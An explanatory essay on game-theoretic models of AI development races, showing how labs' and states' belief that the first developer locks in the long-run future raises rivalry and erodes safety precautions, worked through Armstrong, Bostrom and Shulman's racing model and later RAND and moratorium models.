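# Belief in winner-take-all lock-in and the incentive to race for advanced AI

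## What does it mean to expect the first developer of advanced AI to fix the long-run future?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers instead use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the work people do, or superintelligence (ASI), which would outdo the ablest people in every field. Some people in AI companies, governments and universities expect that whoever first builds such a system will settle who holds power, and whose values prevail, for a very long time. An actor who expects this has a strong reason to build it first, which competes with the wish to be careful.

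Suppose a lab has a powerful new system nearly ready. Its engineers want three more months to test for dangerous behaviour, but a rival is close behind. If coming second meant losing some customers, the lab would probably take the three months, since sales can recover and a serious accident might not be survivable. But if the managers believe that a rival who finished first would permanently run the world by its own values, testing for three months would seem to risk everything they care about for a modest reduction in the chance of an accident. Their belief about coming second changes the choice, even though the system is equally dangerous in both cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how worry that a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage might push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

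### From a lead to lock-in

People who expect the first developer of advanced AI to fix the long-run future believe three things: being first gives a lasting lead, that lead gives dominance over rivals, and dominance can become permanent. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements about AI, finds nearly the same sequence of claims among them, and calls this position the "dominance doctrine".

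The argument for a lasting lead depends on AI that does AI research. While people do the research, a rival can hire some of them, read what they publish and catch up. As Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, once AI systems do most of the research, the pace depends on how good a developer's existing systems are, so the developer with the best systems improves fastest and the gap widens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy calculation for whole economies. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy with a head start stays ahead by a constant ratio. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio grows too. In the paper's example, an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power t², and one economy is one unit of time ahead of the other. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at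 t = 2, although both follow the same curve.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, points out that espionage, independent discovery or the spread of know-how could close the gap between the first developer and its rivals. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with a great deal of help from espionage.

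Even a lasting lead in AI need not give dominance, because a country could stay years ahead and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to do anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. By that definition, a country would not have the advantage if a rival had even one submarine that could still launch its missiles.

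Proponents think AI could meet the standard through missile defences that cancel nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or very large swarms of coordinated drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a leader that might meet it without using military force, by buying up scarce minerals and the best sites for power generation, filing patents on an enormous scale, shaping regulation in its own favour and building industry in space before anyone else can.

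Expecting the winner's dominance to be permanent is a further claim. Lock-in means that some values, rulers or institutions become nearly impossible to change for a very long time. Bostrom calls the single dominant power that might cause it a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship. Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop internal challenges before they grew, and later writers add that AI servants with unwavering loyalty could help. But a state can defeat every foreign rival and then collapse from within. Amadori and colleagues remark that nobody knows whether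 the winner of an AI race could maintain internal order.

All three claims also assume that the winner controls the AI it has built. Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents accept much the same forecasts about the pace and power of AI but expect its developers to lose control of it. In that case, the first developer would not determine the long-run future, and its AI would cause a shared catastrophe that harms every developer.

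### How lock-in differs from a winner-take-all market

In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets almost everything and the others get almost nothing. Some technology markets come close, because users gather where other users already are. Yet Google displaced AltaVista in web search, and Facebook displaced MySpace within a few years of opening to the public. A company that loses such a market keeps its legal rights and whatever money it has left, and newcomers can still compete with a better product.

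*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race to AGI with a conventional patent race, in which the first mover gains market share. In the paper's mathematical model, the second mover in the AGI race loses its military, economic and political sovereignty. The model's payoffs assume this loss, so its results are not evidence for it.

Lock-in removes the chance to reverse the outcome later. Bostrom lists the ways in which a world of many states limits the damage when one of them goes wrong. Other states overtake it, some of its people emigrate, foreign science and technology spread into it, and more successful neighbours offer a model for reform. None of these would operate under a bad singleton, because no other society would exist outside it. An executive who expects the first lab to take nine-tenths of the revenue has a reason to hurry, but can lose at most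 the company, whereas an executive who expects lock-in sees no such limit on the possible loss.

### Payoffs and two simple games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. When the outcome is uncertain, the player's expected payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

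*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries competing for superintelligence. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W lies between 0 and 1. W is how much worse an actor expects to fare if a rival succeeds safely than if it does so itself. With a payoff of 0 for disaster, we can work through the lab's decision using invented numbers. Suppose releasing at once gives the lab a 70% chance of coming first, and its system, if first, has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Testing cuts these chances to 50% and 1%. If we assume the rival's system is safe, releasing is worth 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × (1 − W), and testing is worth 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × (1 − W).

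| The lab's choice | Second place means lost sales (W = 0.05) | Second place means a rival's values for good (W = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.950 | 0.695 |
| Test first | 0.970 | 0.545 |

Testing is the better choice when W is below 0.15, and releasing is better when W is above that. The lab cares about disaster at every value of W. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group commentary on Bostrom's book, points out that even a ruthless competitor benefits from safety, since whoever wins control of the world also has to live in it. As W rises, the lab weighs that concern against a bigger loss.

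The calculation holds the rival still, whereas real rivals respond. To handle that, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Let two labs, A and B, each either hold back for safety or race. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second, and a higher number is better. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma:

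| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise from B to hold back does not help, because A would gain by racing even if it believed the promise. To avoid this outcome, the labs need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing that an outsider can enforce.

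Now exchange the 3s and the 4s, so that each lab likes mutual restraint better than racing ahead alone. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a coordination game or a stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races. Both labs holding back is a Nash equilibrium, as is both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each lab expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Reassurance about B's intentions can therefore change A's choice, which it can't do in the prisoner's dilemma because A does best to race whatever B does.

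Belief in lock-in can affect which of the two games the labs think they are playing. The more a lab expects to gain by racing past a careful rival, the closer its payoffs come to those of the prisoner's dilemma. Fear of a shared catastrophe can move its payoffs closer to those of the other game.

### Why a false belief can drive a race

Every payoff in these tables is an expected value. The lab has to choose before anyone knows whether second place is worth 0.95 or 0.1, so the true value of W can affect the choice only through what the managers believe about it.

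They don't have to be convinced of lock-in either. If they give it a probability q, and otherwise expect only lost sales, the W they should use is 0.05 + 0.85q, which passes the tipping point of 0.15 once q exceeds about 12%. A manager who gave each of the three links a 50% chance, given the ones before it, would give the whole chain a 12.5% chance. That manager would be a sceptic by most standards but would still release early. The threshold depends on the assumptions. If hasty release carried a 20% risk of disaster instead of 5%, q would have to reach about 74%.

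If the managers release early and lock-in was never possible, they have accepted a 3.5% chance of causing a disaster (70% of 5%) in return for some protection for their sales. Testing would have reduced that chance to 0.5%.

States have made a related mistake before, building expensive weapons programmes because they misjudged their rivals. The historical essay *Are you really in a race?* describes how émigré physicists pressed for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German monopoly on it, even a temporary one. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942, but the American programme continued and took 0.4% of national output in its peak year. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961, and the United States hurried to build its own. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet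 total at four, against about forty American missiles. The Soviet Union, in turn, wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and it built the largest biological weapons programme in history after the Americans had shut theirs down.

The essay selects races that rested on mistakes, so it cannot show how common such races are. It also mentions errors in the other direction, such as American analysts' belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb. The mistakes concerned the rival's progress or intentions, not what the winner would get, but both kinds of mistake affect the lab's calculation. Overrating the rival distorts the probabilities, and overrating the prize distorts W.

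*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore assesses the risks of a race narrative as well as those of an actual race. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further and argued that each country was in less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In a trust dilemma, that perception can make itself true. If A wrongly thinks that B is racing, A races, B sees this and races too, and A's belief is now correct. A belief that the winner will gain permanent supremacy is much less able, if at all, to make itself true. Two countries can race for permanent supremacy, and a third may still catch up with the winner a year later.

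## How does a wider gap between winning and losing reduce safety in the simplest race model?

A lab that skips testing gives its rivals a reason to skip theirs. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that reaction. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published a journal version in 2016. Researchers have since extended or disputed the model in many later models of AI races.

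### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

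The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the losers never finish. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. After a disaster every team gets 0.

Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same quantity as W in the example of the lab choosing between testing and releasing.

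μ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ = 1, the strongest possible team is one point more capable than the weakest, so the weakest can tie by taking no precautions while the strongest takes them all. If μ = 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

### The equilibrium when nobody knows who is ahead

The model is easiest to solve when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption fits less well now that developers publish test scores for each new model. Nothing distinguishes the teams in this case, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

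Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay put. Its score rises by ε, which changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival. Capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average, because the AI works with probability s, and seeing a rival win with the same precautions is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore

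ε · s · e / μ.

The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, and a disaster turns a payoff of 1 into 0. The expected cost is

ε / n.

If the gain is larger than the cost, every team cuts its safety further, and if it is smaller, every team adds some back. They stop where the two are equal:

s = μ / (en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions when μ is at least en. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Teams gain less from cutting safety when s is low, because winning is worth less when it will probably end in disaster. They therefore stop cutting before safety reaches zero.

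If two teams race with μ = 1 and e = 1 and both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to follow. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others until no team gains by going further. In this example, the process stops when both teams reach s = 0.5. Each team still has an even chance of coming first, but half of all races end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff falls to 0.25.

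With lower enmity, the two teams cut safety less. At e = 0.75 they choose s = 2/3, which leaves a 33% risk of disaster, and at e = 0.5 they take full precautions and there is no risk. Reducing enmity further makes no difference.

Five teams take full precautions only if enmity is 0.2 or less. The risk of disaster is 60% at an enmity of 0.5, 73% at 0.75 and 80% at 1. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose corner-cutting causes the disaster, but at any given level of safety it gains as much as before from a small cut. In a newer model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, each firm also devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Total risk also rises with the number of labs in the calibrated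 cases of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026).

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solve two more versions. In the private-information version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1),

or full safety if that fraction exceeds 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, because a team that would probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous. As long as μ is below en − e + 1, the overall probability of disaster is

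1 − (μ × n) / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

In the public-information version, every team knows every team's capability, and only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the top team's lead in capability over the runner-up. If the top team chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping to a safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the top team win gives the runner-up (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore stays back as long as es is no more than Δ, so the top team can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The larger its lead, the more careful it can be, until it reaches that maximum. When μ is no greater than e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is greater than e, the probability is that expression plus (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n).

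The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 1.

| Enmity | Two teams, no information | Two teams, private information | Two teams, public information | Five teams, no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% |

Two teams are safest when they know nothing about either team's capability. A team that does not know whether it is strong or weak has to assume an even chance of winning, and so an even chance of suffering from its own carelessness. A team loses that restraint if it learns that it is weak, or if both teams learn that they are close in capability.

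Enmity matters less in the private-information column than in the others. As e shrinks towards 0, the risk there falls only to 33%. Under the formula for s, when enmity is low, stronger teams use nearly all their extra capability to be safer, so every team's score ends up almost the same. A team that added a little more safety would fall behind weaker and less careful rivals. It therefore limits its precautions to keep a more dangerous team from winning, even though it would otherwise hardly mind losing.

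Private information becomes safer than public information when capabilities vary more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 3, the risk is 15% with private information, 30% with public information, and zero with no information. Under private information, a winner is reckless only if it is weak, which means that every team must be weak, and that becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. Under public information, a winner is reckless if the second team happens to be close to it.

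The advantage of ignorance depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a lead only raises the chance of winning. They still found that knowing nothing was at least as safe as private information. But public information was more dangerous than private information only when a small lead greatly raised the chance of winning. In their simulation with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch came when a lead of 0.1 gave about a 65% chance of winning. With more luck than that, public information was safer than private information because it let weak teams see that they were far behind and stop taking risks.

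They suggest that the United States might have avoided its mistaken missile build-up of the late 1950s if the Soviet Union had credibly disclosed how many missiles it really had. Instead, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

Secrecy also does harm that a model with a single round of choices cannot capture. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other over time and can speed up in response to each other. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can therefore sustain a joint slowdown only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust-building, and the EA Forum's *AI race* adds that publicising their result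 might encourage a culture of secrecy. The finding that ignorance is safer is a poor basis for policy, and the effect of enmity does not depend on it.

### Where lock-in enters

Armstrong and colleagues take e as given. They assume that the first AI will be very powerful but do not ask how long its owner's advantage will last. The following illustration adds the duration of that advantage to their model.

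Take the worst case, in which a team whose rival has just won is as badly off as it would be after a disaster. Suppose the team expects to recover a share r of that loss later, by catching up, by copying the winner's technology or because the winner's regime reforms or falls. Then

e = 1 − r.

If a loss is permanent, r = 0. With two teams, no information and μ = 1, a team that expects to recover half its loss has an enmity of 0.5. If both teams expect this, there is no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if both expect to recover a quarter, and 50% if both expect to recover nothing. The technology, the teams and their capabilities are the same in all three cases.

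Like W, r is what the teams expect, so two teams that wrongly believe in lock-in will run a 50% risk of disaster even if the loser would in fact have recovered half its loss. Had they expected that recovery, they would have taken no risk. If both teams give lock-in a probability q and otherwise expect the loser to recover half its loss, enmity is 0.5 + 0.5q and the risk of disaster is q/(1 + q), which is 9% when q is 10% and 33% when q is 50%.

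Permanence does not by itself produce high enmity. If losing is only a fraction L as bad for a team as a disaster, then e = L(1 − r), so a team that expects to live fairly well under the winner (say, L = 0.3) has low enmity even if the arrangement lasts forever. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that enmity rises when competitors are hostile to each other and when the technology gives its owner much more power. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. States building a new fighter jet are unlikely to take many safety risks even against a bitter enemy, because coming second does them little harm. Lock-in raises the stakes in the second way, by increasing the winner's power, and it does the most harm between competitors who already fear each other's values.

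Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity, e, by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues use the same model to study a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits, which works by lowering e.

### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but treat them as beyond the paper's scope. Belief in lock-in makes this preference easier to understand. People can outlast a temporary tyranny, but someone who expects a cruel regime to last for ever, with no escape, might judge it worse than extinction.

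The derivation for teams without information also holds when enmity, e, is above 1. With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 2 gives a safety level, s, of 0.25 and a 75% risk of disaster. With public information, a runner-up with e above 1 would accept even certain disaster to stop the leader, so it drops all its precautions. It then has nothing further to cut, and the leader can stay ahead with a safety level equal to its lead, Δ, however much enmity rises. The risk therefore stays at 67%. Once enmity passes 1.5, two teams are in more danger without information than with public information, and the paper's rule that ignorance is always safest no longer holds.

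The model probably understates the danger from such teams, because in the model they can influence the outcome only by winning. A real actor that preferred disaster to a rival's victory might sabotage the rival's precautions or attack its facilities, and it would have no reason to share methods that made the rival's AI safer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the score c − s, each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. If it reduced progress by k units instead, the same derivation would give s = μ/(ken). Because k and e are multiplied together, halving k helps as much as halving enmity, e. With two teams and μ = k = e = 1, either change would reduce the risk from 50% to zero.

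Researchers disagree about how much safety work slows development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats safety testing as an "alignment tax" that slows development, and points to safety researchers who resigned from leading labs in 2024 because they thought release dates were taking priority over safety. The resignations suggest that people inside the labs saw a trade-off, but do not show how large it was.

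Other work finds that some kinds of safety require little sacrifice in performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data to make it better behaved, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence gives no reason to assume that safety must make models less useful. Safety work may even advance capability, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that such spillovers change the burden a safety rule imposes.

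These results concern how capable the finished system is, but the race model is about who finishes first. A lab that spends three months looking for dangerous behaviour finishes three months later, even if its system is no less capable. The assumption therefore seems too pessimistic for some training methods and about right for testing and delayed release.

Making safety easier to achieve might also help less than the formula implies. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model in which developers can respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier and more capable systems, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Competition can then cancel the whole safety benefit, except when a developer already gets nearly all the performance it can and so would gain little by taking more risk.

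The model also has each team choose its level of safety only once. A real lab could become more cautious when its system began to look dangerous, or less cautious when a rival drew close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shares this limitation, but suggests that in a race over time it would make sense to pause until the gain from more safety work fell below that from pre-empting the opponent. Repeated choices also let teams punish one another for cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of punishment can sustain a slowdown, though not when the risk of disaster is low. The equilibrium in Armstrong and colleagues' model is best read as the outcome when teams can neither make agreements nor respond to each other's conduct.

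A race over time could also be riskier than the original model implies, because a team that eventually loses may run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by counting the loser's precautions towards overall safety. If both teams' precautions count equally, their formula gives a 75% risk for two teams with no information, μ = 1, e = 1 and no luck, compared with 50% when only the winner's count. The risk is higher because each team gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less.

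Setting the payoff from disaster at 0 looks like a refusal to consider anything worse, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents its own model as a departure on this point. There a disaster costs C, which can be greater than the value of winning, so the payoffs are 1, 1 − W and −C. But adding the same number to every payoff, or dividing them all by the same positive number, changes no one's choices. Add C and divide by 1 + C, and the payoffs become 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0. These are the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues with

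e = W / (1 + C).

Doubling the gap between winning and catastrophe halves enmity if the loss from coming second stays the same. Even a team that expects to lose everything if a rival wins (W = 1) has an enmity of only 0.5 if it thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as winning is good (C = 1). The original model can therefore represent a disaster of any size, so the new results in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* must come from its other changes, such as making states choose only between pausing and racing. Models with a separate term for catastrophe do make it easier to see that fear of disaster lowers enmity while fear of lock-in raises it, since the first enters the denominator of e and the second enters the numerator.

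The model also assumes that every team has the same enmity, and this restriction matters more for belief in lock-in. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but do not work it out. Suppose, again with two teams, no information and μ = 1, that one team believes in lock-in and has an enmity of 1, while the other, a sceptic, expects to recover half its loss and has an enmity of 0.5. Two sceptics would take full precautions. Solving the two teams' conditions together gives a safety level of about 0.68 for the believer and 0.78 for the sceptic, with a 28% risk of disaster. Although its own enmity is unchanged, the sceptic cuts its precautions because a careless rival has become more likely to win, and a careless rival's victory is worth less to it than a careful one's.

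## Can fear of a shared catastrophe outweigh the pull of the prize?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a worse disaster lowers enmity, which makes every team more careful until its precautions are complete. Three newer models treat catastrophe as a separate cost, and their results conflict. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough cost turns the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds cases in which a state does best to stop even if its rival keeps racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. All three models assume that states understand the danger and want to avoid it. The models differ in how much a state can reduce the danger by holding back when its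 rival does not.

### When one country's haste endangers both

In a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham and colleagues model two countries, such as the United States and China, that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI. It gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B, which includes whatever it gains by adopting its rival's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country has accelerated, c is subtracted from both payoffs when AGI arrives, to represent the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

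Take a country whose rival keeps to the baseline pace. By accelerating, it raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). It also brings on the cost c, which neither country would otherwise have paid. It therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival is already accelerating, the country suffers c whatever it does. Accelerating too raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5, the same gain as before. Racing is therefore the best answer to racing in this model, however large c is. When the inequality holds, racing is also the best answer to restraint, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is the larger side of the inequality, they are in a trust dilemma.

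The next table gives one country's expected payoff when x = 0.3, A = 100 and c = 10.

| | Loser gets B = 60 | Loser gets B = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 80 | 60 |
| This country accelerates, the rival does not | 78 | 66 |
| Both accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| The rival accelerates, this country does not | 62 | 34 |

With B = 60, the gain from accelerating is 8, less than the cost of 10, so each country prefers to hold back if the other does. With B = 20, the gain is 16 and both countries race, although each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. The catastrophe is equally bad in both columns. The only difference is the loser's position, which is what a belief in lock-in changes. The tipping point is B = 50. A country that expects the loser to get 20 under lock-in and 60 otherwise reaches that point if it gives lock-in a 25% probability.

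The race can start even if only one country believes in winner-take-all lock-in. A country that thinks the loser's payoff is 20 accelerates whatever its rival does. The rival may think the loser's payoff is 60, but once it realises that the first country will race, it does better by racing too (a payoff of 70 rather than 62). Abraham and colleagues leave such differing perceptions to future work.

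Belief in lock-in also makes restraint harder before it turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the left-hand column, a country that holds back gains 2 if its rival does the same and loses 8 if it doesn't, so it needs to be at least 80% sure that its rival will hold back. In general, the confidence it needs is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. If B fell from 60 to 55, this threshold would rise to 90%. The game would still formally be a trust dilemma, but governments can rarely be that sure of what a rival is doing in secret.

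The RAND report also lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with a smaller return from partial progress in each round that passes without it. Both might agree to keep to the baseline pace on the understanding that if either ever accelerates, both will accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. If the returns along the way are the same at either pace, the report's condition for the agreement to hold reduces to

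c > a(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where a is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round. A cheat gets its head start only if AGI arrives in the very round in which it cheats. If AGI arrives later, the cheat has started a race that carries the full cost c and has no lead to show for it. With B = 20, the agreement holds as long as a is below 62.5%, even though a single round with the same payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma.

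Restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI looks distant. Abraham and colleagues keep *a* fixed, but if it rises as the technology matures, the threat eventually stops working. Countries that foresee this have less to lose by cheating earlier, since a race is coming anyway. The agreement also works only if each country can see what the other is doing. It is more fragile if accelerating brings larger benefits along the way, as it probably does for companies that win customers with the newest model.

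Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), gives the United States and China the option of sabotaging each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each state does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might supply, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only once Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others. The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repetition, but in both a shared danger can make rivals cooperate.

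### When the winner's caution decides the risk

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. A state again receives 1 for its own safe victory, 1 − W for a rival's safe victory and −C for a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and its system is certain to be safe if it wins. A state that races wins safely with probability s, which the paper sets at 0.85.

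Two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. A state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures how unpredictable the race is. Racing while a rival pauses adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to a state's lead. With σ = 0.1, this raises an even chance of winning to 82% and lowers the paused rival's chance to 18%.

Suppose first that the rival pauses. Call a state's chance of winning P if it pauses too and Pʳ if it races. Racing gains it (Pʳ − P)W through the better chance of winning. But it now wins recklessly, and in a fraction 1 − s of those victories its payoff falls from 1 to −C. That costs Pʳ(1 − s)(1 + C). It does better to pause if

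C ≥ W(Pʳ − P) / ((1 − s)Pʳ) − 1.

Now suppose that the rival races. Pausing reduces the state's chance of winning from P to a lower value, Pˢ. The loss is sW(P − Pˢ), because whoever wins a race between two reckless states wins safely only with probability s. In return, the state avoids catastrophe in the cases where it still wins, which is worth Pˢ(1 − s)(1 + C). It does better to pause alone if

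C ≥ sW(P − Pˢ) / ((1 − s)Pˢ) − 1.

For two equal states, these conditions are C ≥ 2.59W − 1 and C ≥ 9.86W − 1. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state matches its rival's pause when C is above about 1.59, but pauses alone only when C is above about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is half as large (W = 0.5), the thresholds fall to about 0.29 and 3.9.

The two thresholds are far apart because pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe much more when the rival also pauses. A state that joins a paused rival cuts the risk from 12.3% to zero, while a state that pauses as its rival races cuts it only from 15% to 12.3%, since the reckless rival will probably win. In both cases, the state's chance of winning falls by about 32 percentage points.

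The numbers are easier to judge as enmity, which is how bad a state considers a rival's safe victory relative to a catastrophe. In this model, enmity equals W/(1 + C). A state matches a rival's pause if its enmity is below about 0.39, and pauses alone if it is below about 0.1. A state that dreads a rival's permanent rule almost as much as extinction has an enmity close to 1, so it does best by racing whatever its rival does.

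The paper sorts outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they face a trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which occurs only when one state is well ahead, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The following ranges of C come from the paper's formulas, with s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1.

| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
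| Equal states, W = 1 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 0.5 | below 0.29 | 0.29 to 3.9 | none | above 3.9 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 1 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| Lead of 0.2, W = 0.5 | below 0.18 | none | 0.18 to 1.28 | above 1.28 |

A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states act alike. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the leader still wins 62% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 5.7%. But if the leader pauses, the laggard can roughly triple its chance of winning by racing, from 12% to 38%. At W = 1, the catastrophe therefore has to be much worse for the laggard to pause too (3.56, compared with 1.59 between equals).

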